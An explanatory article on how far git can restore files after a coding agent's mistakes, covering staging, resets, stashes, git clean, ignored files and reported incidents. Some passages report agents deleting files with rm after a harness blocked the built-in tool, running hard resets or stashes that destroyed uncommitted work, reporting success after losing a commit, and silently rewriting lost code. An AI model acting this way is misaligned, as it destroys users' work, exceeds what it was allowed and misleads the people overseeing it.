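# Can git undo a coding agent's mistakes?

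## What is the belief, and what are git and a coding agent?

Git is a version control system, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files so that developers can view or restore them. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 for work on the Linux kernel, and it has since become the standard version control tool. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's machine to carry out a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Agents sometimes delete the wrong folder or overwrite a file they weren't asked to change, and many developers rely on git to undo these mistakes.

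In its strong form, the belief is that git can restore anything a coding agent breaks. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, DavidAI311 urges readers to start Claude Code with the option in the title, which turns off all approval requests, and to save the project in git before each change. If Claude then breaks something, one git command "restores everything instantly". *YOLO Is the Only Honest Agent Mode*, a post on a developer's blog, expresses the belief with the slogan "Everything in git means everything is reversible". (YOLO, "you only live once", is slang for running an agent that never stops to ask.) The slogan is broader than the post's advice, which lists separate precautions for infrastructure, including scripts that reverse database changes.

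The weaker form covers only committed work, meaning versions that someone has deliberately saved in git's history. *Undoing Things*, a chapter of the handbook on git's website, says that committed work "can almost always be recovered", even from a deleted branch, but that uncommitted work, once lost, "is likely never to be seen again".

In a passage on ways of merging code, the developer Simon Willison writes in *Using Git with coding agents* that "everything in git can always be undone". He later makes the more careful claim that if you lose code you had committed or stashed (set aside with git's stash command), the agent can probably find it. Both claims depend on what counts as being "in git". A file can be in the project folder for months without git storing a copy, and an agent can access much more than the project folder.

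### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot open a file or run a program, so a second piece of software, the harness, does that for it. Willison's *How coding agents work* describes the arrangement as a loop. The harness sends the model the developer's request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool request in the agreed format, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls. A simple version takes a few dozen lines of code.

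Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer who types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Longer tasks take many more rounds, up to hundreds in a session according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the tools come with the harness and do one fixed thing, such as reading a file or replacing a passage in it. The shell tool gives the agent a much wider range of actions, because a shell is a program that runs typed commands. The command `rm` deletes a file, `git` starts git, and the agent can start any other installed program the same way. These commands run with the developer's privileges, so the operating system ordinarily treats a command from the agent exactly like one from the developer.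 Anthropic describes the agent's reach as "Any command you could run". Willison (2025) concludes in *Designing agentic loops* that a rogue agent can do whatever the developer could do at the keyboard.

This makes the extent of a mistake hard to limit and hard to see. The makers of a harness can have its built-in tools refuse certain files or ask first, but those rules do not apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues collected reports in which a harness blocked deletion through the built-in tool and the agent deleted the file with `rm` instead. Harnesses also screen the text of shell commands, but a screen that stops `rm` may let through `unlink` or a line of Python with the same effect. The text of a command can also fail to show what the command will do. In one scenario the researchers describe, an agent runs an ordinary build command on a project that includes a malicious software package.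 The package's build script reads the user's private key and changes the shell's settings, but a developer reviewing the agent's commands would see only the build command.

The project folder alone does not confine the agent either. DavidAI311 advises readers to start Claude Code inside the project folder, saying this limits its scope to that folder. Doing so sets where commands run by default, but a shell command can still write anywhere else the developer's account can, unless a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) prevents it. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, most either leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on or offer to rerun a failed command outside it.

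The settings determine how much a person sees before the agent acts. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and shell command. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Many commands therefore run before anyone has read them, so the developer has to rely more on being able to undo them.

### What git keeps

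A repository is a project folder whose history git keeps in a hidden subfolder, `.git`. The working tree is the current version of the project on disk, made up of the files that developers and agents open and edit.

Git records a project's history as commits. Each commit is a saved version of the project with a message, an author, a time and a link to the commit before it. Git's handbook compares each commit to a picture of all the files at one moment. To save space, a new commit refers to the existing copy of any unchanged file instead of storing it again. According to Git's chapter on branches, after a first commit of three files the repository contains five objects: three with the contents of the files, one that lists them, and one for the commit itself.

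Git stores the contents in the object store, which is part of `.git`, and files each version under a 40-character code computed from its contents. If a developer changes one letter and commits again, the new version gets a different code and the old one stays where it was. Nearly every git operation adds data without erasing any, which gives the belief a sound technical basis. The handbook calls a committed snapshot "very difficult to lose", especially for people who regularly copy their repository elsewhere.

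DavidAI311 explains this to beginners by comparing a commit to a photo of a room and git to the album. The comparison is good, except that a commit doesn't automatically include every change. The developer or agent first chooses what to include by running `git add`, which puts a file's current contents in the object store and marks that version for the next commit. The list of marked versions is called the staging area, or index, and `git commit` saves what is on it. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* shows that if someone edits a file after staging it, git lists the file as both staged and unstaged, and a commit at that point saves the earlier version, leaving the later edits only on disk.

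Git tracks the files that are in the last commit or the staging area. Every other file in the folder is untracked until someone runs `git add` on it. The shortcut `git commit -a` stages changes automatically, but only in files that git already tracks, so it skips new files.

Ignored files, which git's manual describes as "intentionally untracked", are files that git has been told to leave out, usually by a list of name patterns in a file called `.gitignore`. Typical entries are log files and build products, which a program can generate again, but developers also list files of passwords so that nobody publishes them by accident. A pattern has no effect on a file that git already tracks. `git add .`, which DavidAI311 recommends for saving everything before a change, skips ignored files, and the status display normally omits them too. A developer can therefore read "nothing to commit, working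 tree clean" while the folder contains important files that git has no copy of.

A branch is a movable pointer to a commit. Each new commit moves the pointer forward, and git reaches older versions by following the links back from there. Because the branch is only a pointer, deleting it does not immediately delete the commits.

A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. Commits reach it only when someone pushes them. Git's *Working with Remotes* notes that a remote may even be on the same machine, where it would help little if the disk failed.

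The timing of pushes also matters. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google developer forum, Saw_Moe reported that an agent had tried to remove one conflicting folder and deleted the whole web application instead. Another user described a routine of committing at every build and pushing to GitHub at the end of each release, and concluded that the project would be safe even if an agent wiped the entire hard drive. The finished releases would be safe, but any commits made since the last one would be lost.

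### A web shop as a worked example

Suppose a developer runs a small web shop and asks a coding agent to fix its discount codes. The project folder is a git repository, and the developer pushed the latest commit to the remote before the agent started. Kansas State University's textbook chapter *Staging and Committing* sorts the files in a repository into committed, staged, unstaged, untracked and ignored. The shop has at least one file of each kind, as well as two things on other people's machines.

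| Item | State when the agent starts | What git has stored | Can it be restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cart.js`, the shopping cart code | Committed, with no edits since | The current version | |
| `prices.js`, the pricing code | Tracked; the developer edited it this morning and has not staged the edits | The last committed version, without this morning's edits | |
| `checkout.js`, the payment page code | Tracked; the developer edited and staged it, but has not committed it | The last committed version and the staged version | |
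| `notes.txt`, the developer's plans | Untracked | Nothing | |
| `.env`, a file of passwords | Ignored | Nothing | |
| `shop.db`, a local database for testing | Ignored | Nothing | |
| The remote on a hosting service | Up to date with the latest commit | Its own copy of every pushed commit | |
| The live customer database | Running on a server, in use by the shop | Nothing | |

The last column is empty because the answer depends on both the item's state at the start and what the agent does. Garbling `cart.js` causes a much smaller problem for the developer than deleting the entire folder, including `.git`. The rows are also connected, because the `.env` file contains the password for the live customer database. Any program the agent starts from the shell can read the password and log in.

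An item is recoverable if the people affected can restore it to its earlier state using records that still exist. For git, this depends on the answers to three questions.

**Was the earlier state recorded?** Git may have one version of a file and lack another. It has the last committed version of `prices.js` but none of this morning's edits. If the agent overwrites the file, the developer can restore a working version from that commit but may still lose the morning's work.

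As Willison notes, git's history is just files on disk, and git has commands for rewriting it. An agent with shell access can run those commands or delete the `.git` folder, where that history is stored. Git's garbage collection also eventually deletes stored contents that nothing refers to any more.

**Did the effect stay inside the repository?** Git can restore files, but not a row deleted from the live customer database. As Zhong and colleagues observe of leaked passwords and keys, nobody can make a stranger unread them. *YOLO Is the Only Honest Agent Mode* describes a harmless example. The author asked an agent only to explore how to add a feature to another company's open-source project, but the agent opened a pull request there (a public proposal to merge new code) under the author's name. The author was pleased with the code. Had it been bad, restoring the local files would have left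 the proposal visible to the project's maintainers.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, git can restore the earlier state. Otherwise, git alone can't, but there may be a copy elsewhere. The shop's hosting company may have a backup of the customer database, and some code editors keep their own file history, which another reply on the forum suggested Saw_Moe try.

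## What can git bring back after an agent discards changes?

A coding agent can discard changes by overwriting a file or by running a git command that throws work away. For tracked files, what git can bring back depends mostly on whether anyone had run `git add` on the missing version. Committing that version as well makes it easier to find and keeps it longer.

### When git stores a file's contents

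`git add` stores a file's contents in the object store as a blob. If the web shop's developer stages `checkout.js`, edits it and stages it again, git writes a second blob and points the staging area to it. The first blob stays in the object store, but nothing refers to it. According to its manual page, `git gc`, the garbage collection command, removes such leftovers from `git add`.

A plain `git commit` stores no further file contents. gitconnected's *Git from the inside out* shows an example in which the commit points to a tree, a list that pairs each file name with the code of its blob. The blob contains no file name.

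Git has no copy of an edit that nobody has added. If the developer rewrites `prices.js` twenty times in a morning and never runs `git add`, no git command can recover any of the twenty versions.

Committed files, on the other hand, can survive an accident that looks disastrous. A developer had ten Claude Code sessions open on one repository when the code editor listed 876 files, with about 181,000 lines, as untracked. The developer had Claude trace the cause through its session transcripts. All ten sessions shared one staging area, which git keeps in a single file, and that file apparently disappeared briefly when two sessions collided. A script that staged each file after Claude edited it then ran `git add`. Git created a new staging area containing only that file, and another script committed the result.

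A commit saves the whole staging area, so git treated every file missing from it as a deletion. A third script, which wrote the commit messages, described the change as a routine removal of old logs and project files. But the files were still on disk, and the commit before the bad one was intact. The developer restored everything with a checkout from that commit.

### Restoring a single file

`git restore prices.js` replaces the file on disk with the version in the staging area. The branch and the staging area don't change. The older command `git checkout prices.js` has the same effect, and Git's documentation describes it as a way to discard unstaged changes. If the developer hasn't staged any changes to `prices.js` since the last commit, the staging area still has the committed version, so every edit since that commit disappears. The developer staged the latest edits to `checkout.js`, so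 `git restore checkout.js` would keep them and remove only the edits made after staging.

Both commands can also overwrite the staged version of a file. `git checkout main checkout.js` replaces the file in the staging area and on disk with the version from the newest commit on the main branch. According to Git's manual, `git restore` with the options `--staged` and `--worktree` does the same from the last commit. The previously staged version of `checkout.js` then survives only as a blob that nothing refers to.

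An agent that accidentally deletes a tracked file can get it back with `git restore`, an example included in the manual. Git doesn't record who wrote which uncommitted lines, so if the file also contains someone else's uncommitted work, the command can also discard that work. For example, if the agent makes a bad change to `prices.js` and undoes it with `git restore`, the developer's uncommitted edits from this morning are lost too.

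Users have reported several losses of this kind on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user had added several entries to a bibliography file without committing them. The user gave the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit certain files. The agent then ran `git restore` on the bibliography, which erased the new entries. Neither git's history nor Cursor's had a copy of them.

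The user had wanted the agent to leave the file alone. Leaving it unstaged would have kept it out of the commit, but the agent discarded the edits themselves. The entries were evidently not staged, because if they had been, the `git restore` command that the user quotes would have left them on disk. A Cursor staff member confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run the command, and called this a known issue. Another user doubted that it was a bug, because the command had executed successfully. The command did work as designed, since `git restore` is meant to discard edits without asking.

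### What a hard reset removes

HEAD is git's name for the commit currently checked out, normally the newest one on the current branch. `git reset <commit>` moves the branch to that commit, and the command's options determine what happens to the staging area and the files. In an example from git's manual, a file is in state A on disk, B in the staging area, C in the last commit and D in the commit being reset to.

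| Command | On disk | In the staging area | In the branch's newest commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | A | B | C |
| `git reset --soft` | A | B | D |
| `git reset --mixed` (the default) | A | D | D |
| `git reset --hard` | D | D | D |

After a hard reset, A, B and C have all disappeared from view. C is in a commit that still exists, and the reflog leads to it. B is still in the object store as a blob. A was never anywhere but on disk, so git can't restore it unless it happens to be identical to B or C. If the agent names no commit, git resets to HEAD. The branch then stays where it is, and only A and B disappear. (A hard reset may also overwrite untracked files.)

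James_Prejsnar (2026), in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, describes losing work of type A twice. The user had asked Cursor's agent for a large restructuring of a Java program, in a folder with a lot of uncommitted work. The agent started several subagents, helper agents that each take part of a task, and they overwrote each other's edits because they were all writing to the same working tree at once. This kind of loss can happen without any git command, and git has no copy of an overwritten edit unless someone had staged it.

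The agent then reportedly tried to repair the damage by running `git reset --hard` and deleting untracked files, as `git clean` does. This removed the user's earlier uncommitted features and a set of policy files for AI tools that nobody had committed. The agent then rewrote the missing code without stopping to tell the user.

Cursor's staff suggested checking the stash list and running `git fsck --lost-found`, but warned that git usually can't recover work removed this way. They thought the files were more likely to be recovered from the editor's Timeline, which keeps snapshots outside git, or from earlier versions saved by Windows. They blamed the accident on several agents sharing one working tree with Auto-Run on, a setting that lets the agent run terminal commands without asking.

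A hard reset leaves an entry in the reflog, but the entry doesn't show which program ran the reset. This contributed to a false alarm in March 2026. In *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, mthwsjc_ (2026) shared a Claude Code bug report, issue 40710, on the discussion site Hacker News. According to the issue, Claude Code was fetching the latest state of the remote every ten minutes and hard-resetting the project to match it, which destroyed any uncommitted edits to tracked files.

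*The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) lists more than 95 reflog entries at exact ten-minute intervals and describes a test in which a modified file reverted at the next reset. Monitoring had found no separate git program running at those times, so the issue's author concluded that Claude Code itself was resetting the repository. The evidence looked strong, and Bob presented this conclusion as established.

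The same day, Jarred, a commenter on Hacker News, investigated and replied that Claude Code contains no code that starts such a reset. Jarred thought the developer had most likely scheduled a recurring task, either with Claude Code's `/loop` command or by asking Claude to set up a timed job. Another commenter pointed out that the monitoring had checked for running programs only every tenth of a second, and git commands can finish faster than that. The issue's author later traced the resets to a bug in their own tool, which they were running locally for testing. On every cycle, the tool hard-reset the folder to match the remote, and this had removed the edits.

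A reset to the remote's version takes unpushed commits off the branch, and the developer then has to find them again. Bob also reassured readers that developers who commit often would not notice such a reset because their branch would already match the remote, but that is true only if they also push.

### Finding a lost commit through the reflog

*Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?*, a guide for people who work with coding agents, opens with an accident its author experienced. The author asked an agent to clean up a branch's history before submitting it for review. The agent ran `git reset --hard`, which removed an hour-old commit from the branch, and reported success.

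The commit is still in the object store, and the developer needs only its code to get it back. Few people know such codes by heart, but git writes a line to the reflog every time HEAD changes, including after each commit, reset or change of branch. If an agent had reset the web shop's project by two commits, the log and the repair might look like this:

```
$ git reflog
7d20c4e HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to HEAD~2
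b81f3a9 HEAD@{1}: commit: Reject expired discount codes
52ce07d HEAD@{2}: commit: Add discount field to cart
$ git branch rescued b81f3a9
```

The top entry is the reset. The entry below it has the code of the commit that the branch pointed to just before the reset, and the last command creates a new branch at that commit. This brings back both missing commits because the newer one links to the older. Git's handbook shows the same repair on a repository with five commits, after a hard reset has cut off two of them.

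The developer could also run `git reset --hard b81f3a9` to move the original branch back, but this second hard reset would remove any uncommitted edits made since the first. Creating a new branch doesn't change the files on disk, so it is the better first step when an agent has kept working after the accident. Git also saves the branch's previous position as `ORIG_HEAD` before each reset. If nothing has overwritten `ORIG_HEAD` since, the developer can use it instead of searching for the commit.

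Deleting a branch with `git branch -D` removes the pointer and leaves the staging area and the files on disk unchanged. According to Git's documentation, it also deletes the branch's reflog. But HEAD has a separate log, so commits made while working on the branch still appear in `git reflog` and can be recovered the same way.

The reflog exists only in the local repository. Git doesn't push it, and a fresh clone starts with an empty one.

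If the reflog is missing, the developer can use `git fsck`, which checks the object store for damage and lists dangling objects, meaning intact objects that nothing points to. The handbook demonstrates this by deleting the folder with the reflogs and running the command, which lists four dangling objects, including the missing commit. If the reflog still exists, the command may not list the commit, and the developer may wrongly conclude that it is gone. Git's manual explains that `git fsck` treats reflog entries as references, so a commit that is still in the reflog doesn't count as dangling unless the developer adds the `--no-reflogs` option.

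### Finding staged contents with `git fsck`

Suppose the developer has staged edits to `checkout.js` but not committed them when the agent runs `git reset --hard` in the web shop's folder. The edits vanish from the disk and the staging area. The developer can't recover them through the reflog because no commit included them, but the blob that `git add` created is still in the object store.

To recover the staged version of `checkout.js`, the developer runs `git fsck --lost-found`, which writes the contents of each dangling blob to a file in `.git/lost-found/other/`. These files have codes for names because the reset removed the name `checkout.js` from the staging area. The developer has to search the folder for something distinctive in the missing code, such as a function name, and copy the right file back into place. There may be several near-identical candidates, one for each time someone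 staged a new version. None of them will include edits made after the last `git add`.

Advice on hard resets often overlooks that staged changes may be recoverable. In *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead*, a developer who signs as Adam writes that git provides no way to recover uncommitted changes after a hard reset. The guide to agent accidents says this is because no object exists for changes that nobody committed. Both are right about unstaged edits but too pessimistic about staged ones, so a developer who takes them literally could give up on a file whose contents are still on the disk.

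How much `git fsck` can find therefore depends on how often someone stages changes. A script like the one in the 876-file accident, which ran `git add` after every edit Claude made, leaves a blob for each version even if nobody commits them. If a developer stages only at the end of the day, `git fsck` can't find that morning's edits when an agent discards them at noon.

### What happens to a stash

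`git stash` saves the uncommitted changes to tracked files, then returns the staging area and the files on disk to the last commit. The branch doesn't move. The folder then looks the same as it would after `git reset --hard`, but git has saved the changes. For `prices.js`, stashing would put the morning's unstaged edits into the object store for the first time.

Git's manual describes a stash entry as a commit whose tree records the files on disk. Its two parents are the commit that was HEAD at the time and a commit that records the staging area. A stash keeps file names and folders, which a recovered blob does not. Git leaves new, untracked files out of the stash unless someone adds the `-u` option.

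`git stash apply` puts the changes back and keeps the entry on the stash list. `git stash pop` also puts them back but removes the entry, unless the changes conflict with edits made in the meantime, in which case the entry stays.

One Claude Code user says that, more than once, Claude has stashed changes, made bulk text replacements across too many files, and run into conflicts when it tried to restore the stash. Claude couldn't fix the conflicts, so it ran a hard reset. If git behaved as its manual describes, the stashed changes were still on the stash list.

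`git stash drop` deletes one entry from the list of stashes, and `git stash clear` deletes them all. Neither changes the branch, the staging area or the files on disk. According to the manual, the "normal safety mechanisms" can't recover a dropped entry. Git keeps the list of older stashes as a reflog, so dropping an entry also deletes the line a developer would use to find it.

A dropped stash's commit remains in the object store for a while. One way to find it is to use the hash that git prints when it drops the stash, as an example from the tutorial site Baeldung shows. If an agent ran the command, the hash should be in the output that the harness added to the conversation. The developer can restore the changes by passing the hash to `git stash apply`.

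The manual also has a recipe that uses `git fsck` to list unreachable commits, then selects merges with "WIP" in the message, which git puts there by default. If an agent gave its stash a descriptive message instead, this search would miss it, and the developer would have to leave out the "WIP" filter.

*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Dmitry_Razumovskiy, 2026) describes a case that ended better than the one with the bibliography. On 28 March 2026, about two and a half hours into a session in which Cursor's agent had modified more than 25 files, all the uncommitted changes disappeared from the working tree. The agent carried on from the last commit as if nothing had happened. The reflog showed a reset to HEAD at 22:05:11, one second after a stash was created. `git stash` also returns the files to HEAD, so that command alone could account for both.

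Cursor's staff replied that `git stash pop` or `git stash apply` should bring the changes back. By then the user had dropped the stash, but `git fsck` still found its commit, which changed 45 files, adding 641 lines and deleting 183. All of those changes had been unstaged, so git would have had no copy of them if the command had been `git reset --hard` instead of `git stash`.

Nobody established what had run the command. According to the user's logs, the agent was only reading and searching files at the time. Cursor's staff said that the editor's checkpoints (automatic snapshots) don't use git, and suspected an internal operation. The user had already tested and ruled out Cursor's summarising of long conversations as the trigger.

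The user worried most that the agent had kept working. New edits to the old files can conflict with the stash, so the longer an agent works after an accident like this, the harder the repair becomes. The user then made a standing rule that agents must not write code while a stash is waiting to be restored.

### How long git keeps discarded versions

Git's garbage collection never removes a commit that a branch leads to, and it also spares anything that the staging area or a reflog refers to. The limits apply to the reflog's own entries and to objects without any reference. Git's manual gives these defaults:

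- Reflog entries expire after 90 days.
- Reflog entries that the branch's current tip no longer leads to expire after 30 days.
- Unreferenced objects become eligible for deletion when they are two weeks old.

The 30-day limit applies to a commit that an agent has reset away, which is presumably why Adam and the guide to agent accidents both give 30 days as the reflog's lifetime. By the time the entry expires, the commit will normally be more than two weeks old, so the same clean-up can delete it.

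Git keeps staged contents and dropped stashes for only the two weeks, and it counts from when an object was last written, not from when it lost its last reference. There may therefore be less than two weeks to recover them after a discard. If the developer staged `checkout.js` three weeks ago and an agent runs a hard reset today, the next clean-up may delete the blob. It may also delete a stash that someone made last month and dropped this morning.

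These are minimum periods, and git often keeps objects for longer. It starts an automatic clean-up only when the repository contains more than about 6,700 loose objects (ones not yet packed together) or more than 50 packs. A small project may take months to reach either limit, though an agent that stages and commits after every change will reach one sooner than a person would. Git's handbook gives the age for deletion as "a few months", but the manual gives it as two weeks. A developer who has just lost something should plan on the shorter period and avoid running `git gc` until they have recovered it.

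### The web shop's tracked files

The table gives answers for the first three items in the web shop. It applies if the developer notices within a few days and the agent's hard reset goes to the last commit, so the branch doesn't move.

| What the developer wants back | Agent overwrites or deletes the file | Agent runs `git restore` on it | Agent runs `git reset --hard` | Agent runs `git stash`, then `git stash drop` |
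|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cart.js`, committed | Yes, from the last commit | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| This morning's edits to `prices.js`, unstaged | No | No | No | Yes, from the stash's commit |
| The staged edits to `checkout.js` | Yes, from the staging area | Unchanged | Yes, with `git fsck --lost-found`, but without the file name | Yes, from the stash's commit |

The last committed version of `prices.js` is recoverable in every column of the table. If the agent had reset the branch to an older commit, the developer could recover the current `cart.js` through the reflog or fetch it from the remote.

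The answer for `checkout.js` in the first column holds only until the next `git add`. If the agent garbles the file and then stages everything, as agents commonly do before a commit, the staging area points to the garbled version. `git restore` would then restore that version, and the developer would have to find the good one among the dangling blobs.

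## What happens to files git does not track?

Nobody has ever staged the web shop's `notes.txt`, `.env` or `shop.db`, so git has no version of them to restore. An agent can destroy them with an ordinary deletion or with several git commands, of which only `git stash` makes a copy first.

### Why important files stay out of git

Developers keep passwords out of git because a pushed commit is hard to take back. If someone committed and pushed the web shop's `.env`, anyone with access to the repository could read the passwords in the history, even after a later commit removed the file. In *Define "precious" attribute and support it in `git clean`*, a proposed change to git, Thiel (2023) calls files "precious" if they belong to one user or machine and took someone time to create or adjust. In another message, Thiel writes that files such as `.env` must never be tracked.

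People keep other files out of git for practical reasons. A local database changes whenever the program runs, and git can't usefully merge two versions of it. Photos that customers upload to the shop aren't part of its code. A large dataset would swell the repository because git keeps every committed version, and a clone normally downloads them all.

Many teams commit a template of the settings file without real values, and each developer fills in a private copy that git ignores. Zabłocki (2026), in *Idea regarding GIT*, asked git's developers for a way to commit the template and then freeze it, so that git would ignore each developer's own values. brian m. carlson replied that when git has to overwrite such a file, it has no way to determine whether the local changes matter. Carlson's workplace has a script that generates these files and sets up the database. Losing `.env` or `shop.db` does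 fairly little harm in a project with such a script, as long as someone has kept the real passwords elsewhere.

New files can be untracked even though nobody has decided to keep them out of git. If an agent writes twenty source files and nobody stages them, git has no copy of any of them. One Cursor user lost new, unstaged policy files when an agent cleaned up after its subagents.

Developers can also ignore a file without noticing. Git reads ignore patterns from the project's `.gitignore`, from a private list inside `.git` and from a list in the user's own settings that applies to every project. A pattern for a folder covers everything in it. If the shop's `.gitignore` lists `data/` and someone later saves a hand-typed spreadsheet of supplier prices there, git ignores the spreadsheet too. Adding an exception for that one file has no effect, because git doesn't look inside an ignored folder.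 The command `git status --ignored` shows what git is currently ignoring.

### Ignored files are expendable

Ignoring a file keeps it out of git's history and also allows git to overwrite it.

Newren (2025) explains in the thread *Precious files and the .jj directory* that git treats ignored files as expendable. If a developer switches to a branch that has a file with the same name as an ignored one, git silently replaces the ignored file with the branch's version. Junio Hamano, git's maintainer, confirmed this in the same thread and added that merges do it too. If an untracked file that isn't ignored is in the way, git stops and leaves the file where it is.

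The manual page for `git checkout` lists "Silently overwrite ignored files when switching branches" as the default. A developer has to add `--no-overwrite-ignore` to make the command stop instead. A message to git's mailing list, *Ignored files being silently overwritten when switching branches*, demonstrates the loss with a file called `foo.txt`. The message's author had expected the error that git gives for other untracked files, which includes the file's name and a request to move or remove it first. The author accepts the overwriting of build products, which a program can regenerate, but finds it inconvenient for sensitive or important content.

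For this to happen, a file must be tracked on one branch and ignored on another. Newren says this comes about when one person commits the file by accident, another adds it to the ignore list, and then someone moves between the two versions of the project. In the web shop, an old branch might contain a `.env` from before the team started ignoring it. If the agent switches to that branch to compare some code, git replaces the developer's `.env` with the old one. When the agent switches back, git removes the old one because the current branch has no such file. The developer ends up with no `.env`, and the only version in git is the outdated one.

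A forced switch (`git checkout -f`) or a hard reset (`git reset --hard`) also throws away untracked files that are in the way. Git's current manual says that a hard reset "may overwrite untracked files", and an earlier version said that untracked files or folders in the way "are simply deleted". For example, if the agent resets to an old commit that contains a different `notes.txt`, the developer's untracked `notes.txt` is lost. Untracked files that aren't in the way stay on disk. Graphite's guide to the command says that a hard reset to the last commit affects only tracked files. That is nearly always true, but it may not hold when an agent resets to an older commit or another branch.

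A hard reset is more likely to delete a new file if it has been staged. Staging a new file makes it tracked, and a hard reset removes tracked files that aren't in the target commit. If an agent runs `git add .` and then `git reset --hard`, a new file such as `notes.txt` disappears, whereas it would normally have survived without the `git add`. Git still has the staged contents in a blob, which the developer can find with `git fsck --lost-found`.

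### `git clean` and plain deletion

`git clean` exists to delete untracked files. It starts from the current folder and works downwards, and its options decide what it takes:

| Option | Effect, according to Git's manual |
|---|---|
| `-f` | Allows the deletion. By default the command refuses to run without it |
| `-d` | Also goes into folders that are entirely untracked |
| `-x` | Deletes ignored files as well as other untracked ones |
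| `-X` | Deletes only ignored files |
| `-n` | Deletes nothing and lists what the command would have removed |

A second `-f` allows git to delete other repositories inside the folder, which it otherwise leaves alone. In the web shop, dry runs with `-n` would list these files:

```
$ git clean -n
Would remove notes.txt
$ git clean -n -x
Would remove .env
Would remove notes.txt
Would remove shop.db
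$ git clean -n -X
Would remove .env
Would remove shop.db
```

With `-f` in place of `-n`, `git clean` deletes the files without copying them to the object store or the system's recycle bin. The reflog doesn't help either, because HEAD hasn't moved. Judis, a web developer, writes that almost all actions in git are reversible but that files removed by `git clean` are gone. That is right, but `git restore` and `git reset --hard` can also permanently destroy unstaged edits. An agent can add the required `-f` as easily as a person can, and Judis observes that the flag gives little protection because people add it without thinking.

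Agents have ordinary reasons to run `git clean`. Leftover build products can make a test fail, and the manual suggests `-x`, possibly with `git reset`, to create a "pristine working directory" for testing a clean build. An agent that follows this advice to fix a broken build will also delete the passwords and the test database. The manual recommends `-X` for rebuilding everything while keeping "manually created files", but this option also deletes ignored files that were created by hand, such as the developer's `.env`.

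The agent can cause the same loss without git, by running `rm shop.db` or starting a program that empties the database but leaves the file in place. A developer may also take longer to notice the loss of a file git doesn't track. If an agent deletes `cart.js`, `git status` lists it as deleted. If it deletes `notes.txt`, the name disappears from the list of untracked files. If it deletes `.env` or `shop.db`, the normal status display doesn't change, so a developer who relies on it to review the agent's work will see nothing wrong until the shop fails to start.

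### The proposal for "precious" files

Git's developers have discussed a remedy for years. Thiel's 2023 proposal, designed with Josh Triplett, would let a project mark files as precious. Git would then keep them out of commits without treating them as disposable. The proposal began as an attribute that `git clean` would respect, and developers later discussed marking the files in `.gitignore` itself.

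Much of the difficulty is that older versions of git wouldn't recognise the new mark. Depending on how a project wrote the mark, an older version might treat a precious file as ignored and delete it, or treat it as untracked, in which case `git add .` might add it to a commit. Thiel generally preferred the second outcome because a developer can still correct a mistaken `git add`. The choice is harder for a file of passwords, and Thiel suggested that git could support both ways of writing the mark and let users choose.

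The manual for git 2.55, released in June 2026, still lists no way to mark an ignored file as worth keeping. In July 2025, Hamano called proper support for such files the only solution, and Newren wrote that users would have to choose between the two existing categories until someone took up the work. When Zabłocki made a similar request in January 2026, another developer pointed back to the 2023 discussion.

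In the meantime, Newren advises leaving a file untracked if its survival matters most, and ignoring it if preventing an accidental commit matters more. This is sound advice for branch switches, but `git clean -f` deletes untracked files and keeps ignored ones, so neither category is safer against every command an agent might run.

### Why `git stash -u` is less destructive than it looks

`git stash -u` (short for `--include-untracked`) also saves untracked files and then deletes them from the folder. It deletes them by calling `git clean`, according to the commit message that added the option to Git. `git stash -a` does the same and includes ignored files.

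*Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* (Kunze, 2026) describes a case on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, that was running a live application. Kunze, who knows little about git and leaves it to Cursor's agent, asked the agent on 22 March 2026 to "git and sync" so that a Windows workstation and the Pi would have the same version of the project. A push from the workstation had failed because the Pi rejected updates while its working tree contained uncommitted changes. These included modified files, deleted documents and several untracked credential files that the application needed to run.

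The agent logged in to the Pi over the network and ran `git stash push -u`, which removed uncommitted changes and untracked files from the working tree. The next push succeeded, so the agent had done what Kunze asked, but the credential files were no longer in the Pi's working tree. Kunze's project rules required the agent to inspect both machines and ask about anything unclear, and Kunze complains that it did neither.

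The credential files were untracked but not ignored. If someone had listed them in `.gitignore`, the stash would have left them in place. A plain `git stash` would also have left them there, though the push might have failed again if the Pi's check counted untracked files.

Kunze's report describes the files as deleted, which is true of the disk. But git had copied them first, as Cursor's staff pointed out. They advised Kunze to run `git stash list` on the Pi to find the entry and `git stash apply` to put everything back. Since the push had meanwhile changed the tracked files, the old changes might conflict with the new ones, so they also gave a command for extracting one untracked file at a time. For the web shop's notes it would look like this:

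```
$ git show 'stash@{0}^3:notes.txt' > notes.txt
```

Here `stash@{0}` is the newest stash, and `^3` selects its third parent. Git adds this parent, which records the untracked files, when you stash with `-u`.

The forum thread closed with no report of whether Kunze got the files back. They should have been recoverable as long as the stash stayed on the list. If the agent had later dropped the stash, they would have been recoverable only until git's scheduled clean-up removed them. The manual's recipe for finding dropped stashes would not have found this one, because the agent had written its own message instead of using git's default.

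If the agent had run `git clean -fd` on the Pi instead, the command would also have deleted the untracked files from the disk, and git would have had no copy.

### Recovery from session logs and other copies

After a `git clean` or an `rm`, a developer has to look for copies that other programs made. The agent's session log is often the best place to start. Harnesses such as Claude Code save the conversation to disk, including each tool request and its result. The log therefore contains the full text of any file the agent created with the built-in tool, what the agent read from existing files, and the old and new passages from each edit. A program or another agent can rebuild the file by replaying these steps in order.

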